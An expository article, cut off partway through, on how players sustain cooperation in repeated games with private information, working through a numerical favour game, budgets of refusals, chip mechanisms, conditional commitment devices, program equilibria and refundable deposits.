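# Cooperation in repeated games with private information through commitment, simulation and limited trust

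## Why does private information make repeated cooperation harder?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same kind of choice repeatedly, and each can base its choice on what the others did before. Game theorists use repeated games to explain why neighbours return favours, rival firms keep prices high together, and doctors refer patients to one another, all without a contract or a court. The explanation is that anyone who lets the others down today gets less from them later. This works best when everyone can tell who let whom down. Often they cannot, because each player has private information that the others cannot check, such as how much of a burden helping would have been.

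### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player example. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
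| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

In a repeated game, players also consider their payoffs in future rounds. Let the discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. A payoff of 1 in every round from the next one onwards is then worth β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1−β).

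Suppose both players use grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player who defects gains 1 once (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). With a discount factor of β, a player has no incentive to defect if 2β/(1−β) is at least 1, which means β is at least 1/3. These payoffs and this threshold come from *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014). *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general form of this condition, which is that the one-time gain from deviating must not exceed β/(1−β) times the loss in each later round.

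The folk theorem generalises the point. If players are patient enough and everyone sees what everyone does, then practically any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure while the others punish it. (The theorem also requires a technical condition on the range of possible payoffs, which does not matter here.) Permanent defection remains an equilibrium too, and the theorem does not explain how players could settle on the better one.

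### The favour game

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is always best for the pair, which makes the punisher's task easy. Many real favours are worth doing only some of the time. For example, covering a colleague's shift makes sense on a free evening but not on the day of a funeral. The favour game, a small numerical example used throughout, models favours of this kind.

In every round, two players each decide, simultaneously, whether to do the other a favour. A favour adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and subtracts either 1 or 5 from the helper's, with equal probability. The amount subtracted is drawn independently for each player in each round, and only that player sees it. Both players see whether a favour took place.

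A favour at cost 1 adds 2 to the total, and a favour at cost 5 takes 2 away. If both players follow the same rule, the averages per player per round are these:

| Rule | Received | Paid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always help | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Help only at cost 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Always helping does no better than never helping. The first best, which is the highest total payoff possible if everyone knew all the private information, is 1 per player per round, and players reach it by helping only when the cost is 1.

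Now suppose that both players can see both costs. Grim trigger then has to allow refusals at cost 5, which the pair wants, while a refusal at cost 1 still ends all favours for good. A player with cost 1 who refuses saves 1 now and gives up an average of 1 in every later round. The player does not gain by refusing if β/(1−β) is at least 1, so the first best is an equilibrium whenever β is at least 1/2. A player who values the next round at 60 per cent of this one easily meets this condition, so any shortfall below the first best at such a β results from the secrecy of the costs.

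### Types, honesty and what counts as efficient

A player's type is its private information, in this case its cost this round. In a Bayesian game, players have types and assign probabilities to each other's types. John Harsanyi gave the general model in 1967. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as it can given its own type, its beliefs about the others' types, and how each of those types behaves.

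A plan that depends on what players report about themselves is incentive compatible if no player gains by misreporting its type. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example of a plan that fails to be incentive compatible. A seller may value an object at 0 or 80, and a buyer may value it at 20 or 100. They trade whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, at a price a mediator sets halfway between the two reports. The plan looks fair and would realise every worthwhile trade if both players were honest, but a seller who values the object at 0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming 80.

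A cleverer procedure, with more rounds of talk or a different order of questions, would not get around this. Myerson explains why using the revelation principle. Whatever the players achieve in equilibrium under any institution, a mediator could also achieve with an incentive-compatible plan, meaning one that makes honesty and obedience each player's best policy. So if no such plan can reach an outcome, no institution can, unless something changes what the players can do, prove or know.

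Players must be willing to take part as well as honest. A plan is interim individually rational if each player, at the interim stage, when it knows its own type but nobody else's, expects at least what it could secure if the others punished it. In the favour game, the worst punishment is never to help, and a player can guarantee itself at least 0 by refusing in return, so every player must expect at least 0. "Always help" fails this test, because a player who has just drawn a cost of 5 would get 3 − 5 = −2 this round and an average of 0 in later rounds.

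An outcome is ex post efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off and none worse off, given everyone's actual types. If both players draw cost 1 and both refuse, the round is inefficient, because mutual help would have given each of them 2. If only one draws cost 1, that player's favour raises the total by 2 but leaves the helper 1 worse off in that round. Both come out ahead only over many rounds, as the roles change. It is therefore useful to consider both the first best, which concerns the players' total payoff, and ex post efficiency, which compares outcomes player by player. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which one evaluates the players' welfare and in whether one takes incentive constraints into account.

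### When only the helper knows the cost

When costs are private, the amended grim trigger no longer works, because a player sees only whether the other did the favour. A player that refused may have drawn a cost of 5, in which case refusing was correct, or a cost of 1, in which case it should have done the favour. The other player can't tell these refusals apart, so it must respond to both in the same way.

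If players never punish refusals, a player with cost 1 saves 1 by refusing to help. A player who never helps averages 1.5 per round against a partner who follows the efficient rule, while the partner averages −0.5. If both players reason this way, neither helps and both get 0.

If they instead punish every refusal with grim trigger, cooperation survives each round with probability 1/4, because honest players both help only when both draw cost 1. Cooperation therefore lasts 4/3 rounds on average. At β = 0.9, the whole relationship is worth about 1.3 to each player, compared with 10 under the first best.

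A relationship this short is also not worth protecting. Let V be its value. Each player gets 1 on average this round and keeps the relationship with probability 1/4, so V = 1 + βV/4. For a player with cost 1, helping raises the chance that the relationship survives from 0 to 1/2, since the other player must help too. That increase is worth βV/2, which must be at least 1 to justify helping. This requires β ≥ 4/3, and no discount factor is that high. The threat of ending the relationship destroys so much of its value that it fails to deter players with cost 1 from refusing to help.

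A gentler trigger does not help either. If each refusal ends the relationship only with probability q, the same steps give the condition β(1 − q²/4) ≥ 1, which no β below 1 satisfies, whatever the value of q. A smaller q preserves more of the relationship but also deters less.

A player will give up 1 to help only if refusing would lower its future payoffs by at least 1 compared with helping. But an honest player refuses half the time, and it must bear the same loss for its refusals to be believable. The average loss is therefore at least 0.5 per player per round, half of the first best. This loss is wasted if nobody receives it, but much of it need not be if the other player receives it as a claim on future favours, which is the idea behind chip mechanisms. In *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, Olszewski and Safronov (2018) prove that, in a class of symmetric two-player games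 with two types, these mechanisms let players get arbitrarily close to the first best as β approaches 1, though never all the way at a fixed β.

Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, study almost the same game as the favour game. The main difference is that the two players' costs are never low at the same time. As in the favour game, they find that helping only at low cost is an equilibrium above a threshold discount factor when costs are observable, but not at any discount factor when costs are private. Their formula gives a threshold of 1/2 for the numbers used here.

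They also had 194 people play the game in a laboratory. A favour was worth 10 to the recipient. It cost the giver 1 with probability 0.45, and otherwise 11 or 15 depending on the treatment. After each round there was an 85 per cent chance of another. Participants did the favour in 53.8 per cent of cases when it cost 1 and in 10.9 per cent when it cost more. They told the two apart well enough, but nearly half of the worthwhile favours never happened. Never helping accounted for an estimated 19 to 52 per cent of play across the four treatments, and the efficient rule, which a selfish player ought to abandon, for an estimated 15 to 42 per cent.

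Degan and colleagues report average efficiency of 63 per cent, which somewhat overstates how well participants cooperated, because the bottom of the scale is a pair who help only when the cost is high. On expected payoffs, a pair who never helped would score about 12 per cent when the high cost is 11 and about 40 per cent when it is 15. Participants therefore do better than the prediction of no favours, but by less than the 63 per cent figure suggests.

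### Three different things called private information

The favour game isolates the effect of payoffs that change each round. Each draw is independent of earlier ones, so a player who drew a 5 last round is no more likely to draw one this round. Over many rounds, a partner can learn something about how often favours come, but nothing about the current draw.

A player may also not know its partner's lasting motives, such as how patient or altruistic the partner is. These stay the same from round to round, so conduct can reveal them. Maor and Solan take the prisoner's dilemma above and let neither player know the other's discount factor, β. A patient player may now defect in the very first round simply because it thinks the other is probably impatient. With their payoffs, a player whose β is 1/2 should start by cooperating only if it thinks there is at least a 1/2 chance that the other will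 do the same and then play grim trigger. At β = 0.8, a chance of 1/8 is enough, because future payoffs matter more to the player. The other player is making the same calculation, so each has to consider what the other believes about it, and what the other believes about that belief. As a result, two patient players can fail to cooperate just because they lack confidence in each other.

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives a related result for altruism in a prisoner's dilemma played once. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, everyone cooperating and no one cooperating can both be equilibria, with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruism varies among players. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that knowing more about people's motives on average would not always be enough to predict whether they cooperate.

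Unobserved actions are a separate problem. If a partner promises effort and the other player sees only a noisy result, that player cannot be sure what the partner did. In the favour game, everyone sees whether a favour took place, and only the reason is hidden. Economists call the first problem moral hazard (getting people to take the right action when others cannot watch) and the second adverse selection (getting people to share honestly what they know). The two can overlap, because a selfish refusal that passes for an honest one works much like an unseen action, and some of the same mathematics covers both. But the remedies differ, since better monitoring of actions would not help in the favour game. Commitment, simulation and limited trust matter here mainly for private information about payoffs that change and motives that last, and hidden actions will come up only briefly.

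### What commitment, simulation and limited trust each change

A commitment device binds a player in advance to a rule of action, which may depend on the other players' devices. Computer programs that can read each other's code can make such commitments, and earlier research showed that they can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out that this research had neglected the losses that private information causes. In the favour game, a player could bind itself to help whenever its cost is 1, but how useful this is depends on how the device learns the cost. The player is as tempted as before to claim a cost of 5 if the device has only its word to go on, unless it can prove what its cost is. Their paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adds devices that let a player disclose its type only under certain conditions, and shows that ex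 post efficient outcomes become possible under some assumptions.

Simulation means running the other player, or a faithful copy, to learn what it will do before choosing one's own action. The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) simulate the opponent's program before they act. In the favour game, simulation could let a player learn the other's whole policy instead of seeing only one act, such as a refusal. For example, the player could give the copy a cost of 1 and see whether it helps. This assumes that the copy is faithful and does not behave better when it is being simulated.

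A trust limit δ is the most a player will give up in one game, relative to its selfish best reply, to raise the players' total payoff. It changes how much a player will risk, but not what the player can promise or foresee. With δ = 1, a player in the favour game helps when the cost is 1 and refuses when it is 5. Two such players reach the first best in a single round, without threats or future rounds. Against a partner who never helps, the same player loses 0.5 per round on average and at most 1 in any round, while a player who always helps loses 3 per round on average.

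## How much can repetition achieve without any other device?

A player who refuses a favour cannot prove that its cost today is 5. But both players know that over a hundred rounds the cost will be 5 about fifty times. A player who refuses eighty favours has almost certainly refused some that cost less, though the other player cannot tell which. The players can therefore agree on how many times each may refuse and let each choose when. Economists call this linking decisions, because one limit covers the choices in all the rounds.

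### Budgets in place of proof

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) gives the general result. In its simplest example, two people vote between two options, each with a mild or strong preference. When they disagree, the one who cares more should win, but both will claim to care strongly. For a single decision, no procedure that treats both people and both options alike does better than a vote with a coin toss to settle ties. With two decisions, the rules can let each person claim a strong preference on only one, so anyone who makes a false claim on one decision can't make a true claim on the other.

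In the favour game, their mechanism would work like this over 100 rounds:

1. The players fix a target rule, which gives the outcome they want for every combination of types. Here a player does the favour if its cost is 1 and refuses if it is 5.
2. Each player receives a budget of reports that matches the known odds. It must report a cost of 1 exactly 50 times and a cost of 5 exactly 50 times.
3. Each player reports a cost for every round, within its budget.
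4. The target rule applies to the reports as though they were true.

A player can no longer exaggerate its costs overall. It can only misreport which favours are costly, and that hurts nobody but itself. If it refuses a favour that would have cost 1 and later has to do one that costs 5, its partner receives as many favours as before, but the player's own cost is 4 higher.

The general proof uses the same idea. It requires the target rule to be ex ante efficient, meaning that before players know their types, no other rule would make one player better off without making another worse off. If a player could gain by shuffling its reports among the rounds, the others would still face the same mix of reports and would lose nothing. A rule with the shuffle built in would then be better for that player and no worse for the rest, so the target rule would not be efficient.

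Some lies remain, because the costs a player draws rarely match the budget exactly. A player who draws a cost of 5 in 54 rounds out of 100 has to do four favours that it should have refused. Each misplaced favour or refusal reduces the pair's total payoff by 2. On average, each player makes about four of these in 100 rounds because of the budget, so the pair gets about 92 per cent of the first best. The figure is 75 per cent over 10 rounds and 97.5 per cent over 1,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that in general the share lost is of order 1/√N for N rounds, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. For bargaining between two players, Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* gives a more refined mechanism whose losses shrink exponentially.

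By the theorem, a player can get close to its target payoff, whatever the others do, by lying only when the budget forces it to. Every equilibrium also comes close to the target. With three or more players, the mechanism needs an extra check on whether some of them are coordinating their reports. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, that the original paper's bound on the number of lies was too tight. The theorem holds with a looser bound.

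The result also requires strong assumptions. Everyone must know the odds of each type, types must be independent across players and rounds, and each player's payoff must depend only on its own type (private values). The result doesn't require payments, which makes it useful for exchanges of favours.

Players must also be willing to stay in the mechanism. Jackson and Sonnenschein imagine a seller who links 500 sales and happens to value the object highly in every one. The budget would force this seller to part with many objects at a loss. They therefore let each player withdraw after seeing all the reports, but only from the whole package. If players could withdraw from single sales, they could lie first and then drop the deals that turned out badly.

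Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, study two agents who repeatedly choose a joint action and have private information about which action they prefer. If each agent must be willing to stay even after the fact, outcomes remain a fixed distance from efficiency, however patient the agents are. This condition is easier to meet in the favour game, because walking away is worth only 0.

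Jackson and Sonnenschein also assume that something carries out the target rule. Nothing does so in the favour game, but a budget makes cheating visible. A fifty-first refusal in 100 rounds breaks the agreement whatever the favour's cost, and the partner can respond by ending all favours. Under plain grim trigger, honest refusals also faced this punishment. Players still need patience to keep to the budget, since an unlucky player may face several favours at cost 5 near the end of the 100 rounds. An impatient player would also be tempted to use its refusals early.

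### Keeping count with chips

Players can get a similar effect by keeping a running count, with no fixed number of rounds. Möbius introduced a version of this in 2001, in a model of favours between two people. Suppose K chips circulate between the players in the favour game. Whoever receives a favour hands over one chip, and a player with no chips receives no favours until it earns a chip by doing one. Both players see every favour, so they can keep count without real chips, and neither has to report anything.

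When K = 1, the player without the chip helps if helping costs them 1, and the holder waits to receive a favour. A worthwhile favour therefore takes place in half of all rounds. The players' combined payoff averages 1 per round, compared with 2 under the first best.

Let V₁ be the value of the relationship to the holder and V₀ its value to the other player. In each round, the chip changes hands with probability 1/2, so:

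V₁ = 1.5 + β(V₀ + V₁)/2

V₀ = −0.5 + β(V₀ + V₁)/2

The future terms in the two lines are identical because each player is equally likely to hold the chip next round. Subtracting one line from the other gives V₁ − V₀ = 2, so the chip is worth 2 to its holder at any discount factor. A player with cost 1 gives up 1 today for a chip worth 2 tomorrow, so it helps if 2β ≥ 1, or β ≥ 1/2. A player with cost 5 refuses, as it should.

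At β = 0.9, the relationship is worth 6 to the player who starts with the chip and 4 to the other. Even honest players would get only about 1.3 from grim trigger.

The loss at K = 1 occurs because a player does not help a partner who has no chips. With more chips in play, players are without chips less often. When both players hold at least one chip, a chip moves in a given direction with probability 1/4, because one player must draw a low cost and the other a high one. When one player has none, a chip moves back to it with probability 1/2. In the long run, each of the two positions in which a player has no chips is therefore half as common as each position in between. There are K − 1 positions in between, so one player or the other has no chips in 1/K of all rounds. Half of the possible gain is lost in those rounds, so the long-run share of the first best is 1 − 1/(2K).

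More chips also require more patience, as the table shows. The last column gives the average length of the relationship if β is the chance of another round.

| Chips (K) | Long-run share of first best | Lowest β at which players help at cost 1 | Average number of rounds at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.88 | 8 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 0.94 | 16 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.96 | 26 |

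The case of two chips, one with each player, shows where the thresholds come from. A player who helps ends the round with one more chip than if it had refused. If the partner also helps, the player keeps its only chip instead of losing it, and if the partner refuses, the player earns a second one. The two chips together are worth 4/(2 − β), and each case has probability 1/2, so the player gains β × 2/(2 − β) on average by helping. This is at least 1 when β is at least 2/3.

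An extra chip gets its owner one more favour, worth 3, if the owner would otherwise have run out of chips. If the partner runs out first, the chip only spares its owner from doing one more favour, which saves 1. A player who already holds most of the chips will probably get only the smaller benefit, and may wait a long time for it. Such a player will give up 1 today for another chip only if they barely discount the future.

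At β = 0.9, the players can use at most three chips. With three chips, the player who starts with two expects 9.2 in total and the other 7.9, compared with 10 each under the first best.

Olszewski and Safronov prove for a similar game that, for any number of chips, a chip is always worth more than the favour a player does to earn it once β is close enough to 1. The players can therefore add chips as they become more patient, and the loss shrinks towards zero. The result also covers games in which types change gradually from round to round.

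The result stops holding in more complex games. If the players are not symmetric, one chip per favour may be the wrong rate, and a chip has to change hands with some probability instead of for certain. If each player has more than two types, even these random transfers may not be enough.

The favour game shows one reason. Suppose that a low cost could be either 1 or 2, with equal chance. Every favour at a low cost is still worth doing, since it gives the partner 3. But even for very patient players, the value of one more chip falls from about 3 for a player with few chips to about 1.5 for a player with nearly all of them. A player with many chips would therefore refuse favours that cost 2, and adding chips would not change this. In a companion paper, Olszewski and Safronov handle many types with a more complicated scheme, in which helping the other player raises the chance of gaining a chip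 and hurting the other player raises the chance of having to give one up. With more than two players, a scheme must also determine who owes the chip when a favour benefits several people. Other economists have studied chips that gain or lose value over time, which can make cooperation more efficient.

### Do people keep count?

The experiment by Degan and colleagues, in which people did about half of the worthwhile favours, also tested whether they keep this kind of count. Each session had about 12 matches with changing partners and about 85 rounds in all. The four treatments varied the high cost (11 or 15) and whether the screen showed a running balance of favours in large, coloured type. The balance added no information, since everyone could already see the full history of the match.

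With these payoffs, the first best is 4.05 per player per round. Starting with one chip each would give an expected 2.86, and two chips each would give 3.48. Both are equilibria in all four treatments. When the high cost is 11, an even better equilibrium, worth 3.98, requires the player who has fallen furthest behind to do the next favour even if its cost is high. It loses less because doing a favour at cost 11 wastes only 1, whereas skipping one at cost 1 wastes 9.

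Degan and colleagues then estimated how common each strategy was in the last five matches of each session. The chip strategies accounted for the following shares of play:

| | Balance not shown | Balance shown |
|---|---|---|
| High cost 15 | 12% | 25% |
| High cost 11 | 29% | 39% |

A sizeable minority kept count of favours, and showing the balance raised that share by a little over ten percentage points. Showing the balance also made the exchange of favours significantly more efficient, but only when the high cost was 11. The rate at which individuals did favours did not differ significantly across the treatments, so the evidence that a visible balance helps is modest.

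Hardly anyone seems to have used the better equilibrium. Degan and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to do very costly favours to restore a balance, and find it more acceptable to excuse someone who has already given a lot. If so, the scheme that is best in theory may not be the best one to propose. The estimates depend on a list of 19 strategies that the researchers chose in advance, and on the assumption that people stick to one strategy and sometimes make mistakes. A participant who kept count more loosely could be assigned the wrong strategy.

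### When nobody knows the odds

A quota of 50 refusals in 100 rounds works because both players know that high costs come up half the time. If one player had the high cost of 5 in 70 per cent of rounds, the same quota would force it to do about 20 favours that it should refuse. The players can't rely on each other to report the odds, because each would gain by claiming that its costs are usually high. Chips avoid the need to set a quota, but a player whose costs are usually high would have none much of the time.

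*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) gives a mechanism that lets each player report the odds of its own values at the start. The mechanism guarantees each player that reports honestly a "fair floor", even if all the others conspire against that player. This floor is the amount the player would expect if everyone's values followed the same odds as its own.

In Csóka's worked example, three players share one item per round and make no payments. The item's value is spread evenly between 2 and 14 for one player and between 5 and 11 for another, and it is always 8 for the third. Giving the item to whoever values it most would produce an average value of 9.94 per round. The three floors are 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, which add up to 9.5, so not knowing the odds reduces the total value fairly little here. The mechanism enforces honesty by keeping a running balance between each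 pair of players, somewhat like chips. A player who exceeds its overdraft limit receives nothing more.

Over T rounds, the guarantees fall short of the floors by an amount of order √T ln T, so the loss per round goes to zero, but slowly. For the player with the widest range of values, Csóka's formula guarantees nothing useful over 100 rounds, about 74 per cent of the floor over 10,000 rounds and about 96 per cent over a million. These are worst-case figures, and Csóka conjectures that a better mechanism could reduce the total loss to order ln T.

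### When costs persist

The favour game draws a new cost in every round, but real costs tend to last, since someone who is ill or overworked this week will probably still be next week. If a player's cost stayed at 5 for twenty rounds, the player would use up its three chips early on and then receive nothing until the cost fell.

Persistence also makes it possible to cheat on quotas. Escobar and Toikka give an example in *Efficiency in Games With Markovian Private Information* (2013), where two firms want to share a market. In each period, the firm with the lower cost is supposed to make the only sale, at the monopoly price. Firm 1's cost is either low or high. Firm 2's cost is either medium, between Firm 1's two levels, or very high. Each firm's cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability p.

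Suppose firm 1 is honest and firm 2 reports a medium cost exactly when firm 1 reported a high cost in the previous period. Firm 2 still reports each cost half the time, so it stays within its quota, which limits how often it makes each report but not when. If p is 0.9, firm 1's cost will probably still be high when firm 2 reports a medium cost, so firm 2 makes the sale in 45 per cent of periods, compared with 25 per cent if it were honest.

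Escobar and Toikka address this with a stricter statistical test. For each firm, the test groups periods by what both firms reported in the previous period and what the other firm reports in the current one. Within each group, the firm must report each cost about as often as that cost would truly occur. Firm 2's trick fails this test because the firm always reports a medium cost after some histories and never does after others. Once a firm fails, random reports with the correct odds replace its own. An honest firm is very likely to pass whatever the other firm does.

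The players can make this an equilibrium without an outside enforcer by applying the test in successive blocks of rounds and punishing anyone who departs from the prescribed actions. Escobar and Toikka show that two players can then closely approximate any efficient payoffs above a punishment level as β approaches 1. With more players, the result needs a further condition, roughly that the players disagree enough about what would be best. Escobar and Toikka also assume private values, communication in every round, and types that change independently across players with known probabilities. Every type must also keep recurring, so that no player stays in the same situation forever.

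In practice, the frequencies take more rounds to settle when changes are slower. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies a related problem in which a designer repeatedly decides whether to give something to one agent and can reward honesty only through future decisions. Even under the best possible rule, efficiency falls over time, and greater persistence makes the outcome worse.

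If types never change, repetition may not solve the problem. Escobar and Toikka point out that in some games with permanent types, equilibrium payoffs stay clearly below the first best however patient the players are. Suppose that each player in the favour game drew its cost once and kept it forever. Under the efficient rule, a player with cost 1 would help in every round and a player with cost 5 would never help. A player with cost 1 would expect 0.5 per round if it were honest and 1.5 if it claimed a cost of 5, because it would still receive favours from a low-cost partner without ever returning them. Counting refusals would not expose the lie, because a player whose cost really is 5 would also refuse every time.

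## What do binding commitments add when private information cannot be proved?

Quotas and chips need many rounds and players who care about the later ones. A binding commitment can work in a single round, because the player who makes it can't break it later. But an unconditional commitment to cooperate does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. If one player commits to cooperate, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it defects, and the player who committed gets 0. Each player would rather commit to "I will cooperate if you do", since the other would then lose by defecting.

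### Promises that depend on other promises

Conditional promises can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players promise to match what the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits.

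These problems disappear if each promise depends on the other player's promise rather than on the resulting action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) does this with computer programs. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. The players cooperate in equilibrium even though they meet only once. Comparing two files always finishes, whereas two programs that tried to predict each other's choices might run forever. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops. Fortnow (2008) extended the approach to programs in general, with payoffs that shrink the longer a program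 runs.

Kalai and colleagues replace programs with commitment devices of any kind, such as contracts or hired agents. Each device need only have a definite response to every device the other player could choose. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Whatever the other spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, including having no lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate.

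Their main theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. A single set of voluntary devices can support, in equilibrium, any payoffs the game can produce that give each player at least what it could secure under punishment. The folk theorem for repeated games supports the same payoffs, but here the players need no future rounds.

The proof must also cover games in which the players can share the gains only by lottery. For example, two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one gives way, that player gets nothing and the other gets 10. A fair lottery over who gives way is worth 5 to each. If they randomised separately, as Tennenholtz's programs do, they could not both get more than 3⅛.

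In the proof, each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, they follow it and settle the plan's lottery with the fractional part of the sum of their numbers. A player who picks its number at random makes the lottery fair, whatever number the other picks. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback actions, which serve as the punishment.

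### Why honesty remains a constraint

The choice of a device can also carry information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be at the first player's home, at the second player's home or at a third place. Digging takes two people, and each player knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If the players can't communicate, they dig it up with probability at most 2/3.

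Each player can now choose between a stubborn device, which stays at home, and a flexible one, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. A player picks the stubborn device if they know that the treasure is at their own home, and the flexible one otherwise. The players then always find the treasure. Neither has a reason to mislead the other, because both want the same thing.

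In most games with private information, players' interests conflict. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) considers players who choose conditional commitments after learning their own types. In equilibrium, they can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's types, would produce them.

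Commitment ensures that the players carry out the plan and punish anyone who doesn't join it. But a device can respond only to the other player's device, so a player with a cost of 1 in the favour game can pick the device meant for players with a cost of 5 without being detected. As DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, the incentive constraint remains because the players in Forges's model cannot verifiably disclose their types.

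### The favour game played once

Without commitment, nobody helps in a single round of the favour game. With commitment, each player could learn its cost and then choose a device labelled "low" or "high". The devices follow this rule:

- If both devices are "low", both players help.
- If only one is "low", that player helps with probability 1/2 and the other does not help.
- If both are "high", nobody helps.
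- Against any other device, the player never helps.

Each player expects the following payoffs if the other is honest:

| Actual cost | Chooses "low" | Chooses "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ × 2 − ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.75 | ½ × ½ × 3 = 0.75 |
| 5 | ½ × (−2) − ½ × ½ × 5 = −2.25 | ½ × ½ × 3 = 0.75 |

A player with cost 1 gets the same payoff from honesty as from lying, so it has no reason to lie, and a player with cost 5 strictly prefers honesty. Each player expects a payoff of 0.75 whatever its cost, which is more than the 0 it could secure under punishment. The rule therefore meets all of Forges's conditions.

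The rule loses a quarter of the first best because, when only one player has a low cost, that player helps only half the time. If it helped more often, players with a low cost would gain by claiming a high one. Let b be the probability that a player helps when it is the only one to report a cost of 1. A player with cost 1 expects a payoff of 1 − b/2 if it is honest and 3b/2 if it claims a cost of 5, so honesty is a best reply only if b is at most 1/2.

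Treating the players differently does not raise the total. If their probabilities are b₁ and b₂, honesty requires 1 − b₁/2 ≥ 3b₂/2 for the first player and 1 − b₂/2 ≥ 3b₁/2 for the second. Adding the two conditions gives b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1, so the average is still at most 1/2.

A rule could also reward a player for admitting to a low cost by sometimes having a partner with cost 5 help that player. Each such favour allows one more favour at cost 1, but the favour at cost 5 lowers the total by 2 and the extra one raises it by 2, so the total does not rise. Helping less often when both costs are low, or helping when both are high, weakens the incentive to be honest and also lowers the total directly. Without payments, no rule gives the players more than 0.75 each on average. By Forges's theorem, the same limit applies to every commitment device, as long as the players cannot prove their costs.

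The limit applies to a single round, so repeated play can exceed it. Two chips also give 75 per cent of the first best in the long run, and more chips give more, but only if the players are patient enough. Commitment therefore adds most for players who are impatient or meet only once. Patient players could also use it to bind themselves to a quota of refusals, so that an unlucky player could not abandon the quota near the end.

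### If players can still walk away

Under the rule above, if just one player reports a low cost, that player can only lose by staying in, so it would withdraw if it could. *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016) studies contracts that players can still reject after exchanging information.

A different rule avoids this problem in the favour game. When only one cost is low, the player with cost 1 helps with probability 3/4 and the player with cost 5 helps with probability 1/4. The player with cost 1 then expects ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 from this case, so it has no reason to withdraw before the lottery. Overall it expects 1, whether or not it is honest. A player with cost 5 expects 0.5, so the average is again 0.75.

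This rule can work even without a commitment device if costs are permanent, the case where counting refusals fails. Very patient players could exchange favours in roughly these proportions of rounds and stop all favours if anyone deviated. They would get close to 0.75 per round, and no scheme could do better, because with permanent costs each player in effect reports its type only once.

*Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares commitment with infinite repetition in a class of games with private values, where the other players can punish a player without knowing its type. In this class, players can use commitment to reach any equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game in a single play. In some of these games, they can also use commitment to reach payoffs that no equilibrium of the repeated game gives.

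### Deposits in games with a last round

Contracts can bind players because courts enforce them, and programs can bind players because nobody can change them after submission. Money held by a third party can serve a similar purpose. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses it in games with a known last round, where cooperation usually breaks down. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect because no later punishment is possible. Nothing they do in the previous round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

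In this mechanism, each player may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after every round. At the end, the intermediary returns the deposits to everyone except the first player to break the agreement. This gives each player something to lose in the last round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the deposit must be at least the gain from defecting in the last round, which is 4 − 3 = 1 with the payoffs used here. This minimum does not depend on the discount factor or the number of rounds.

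Two rounds are enough to show how it works. Let β be 0.9, and let each player deposit 1 after the first round:

- In the last round, a player gets 3 plus its deposit of 1 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to defect.
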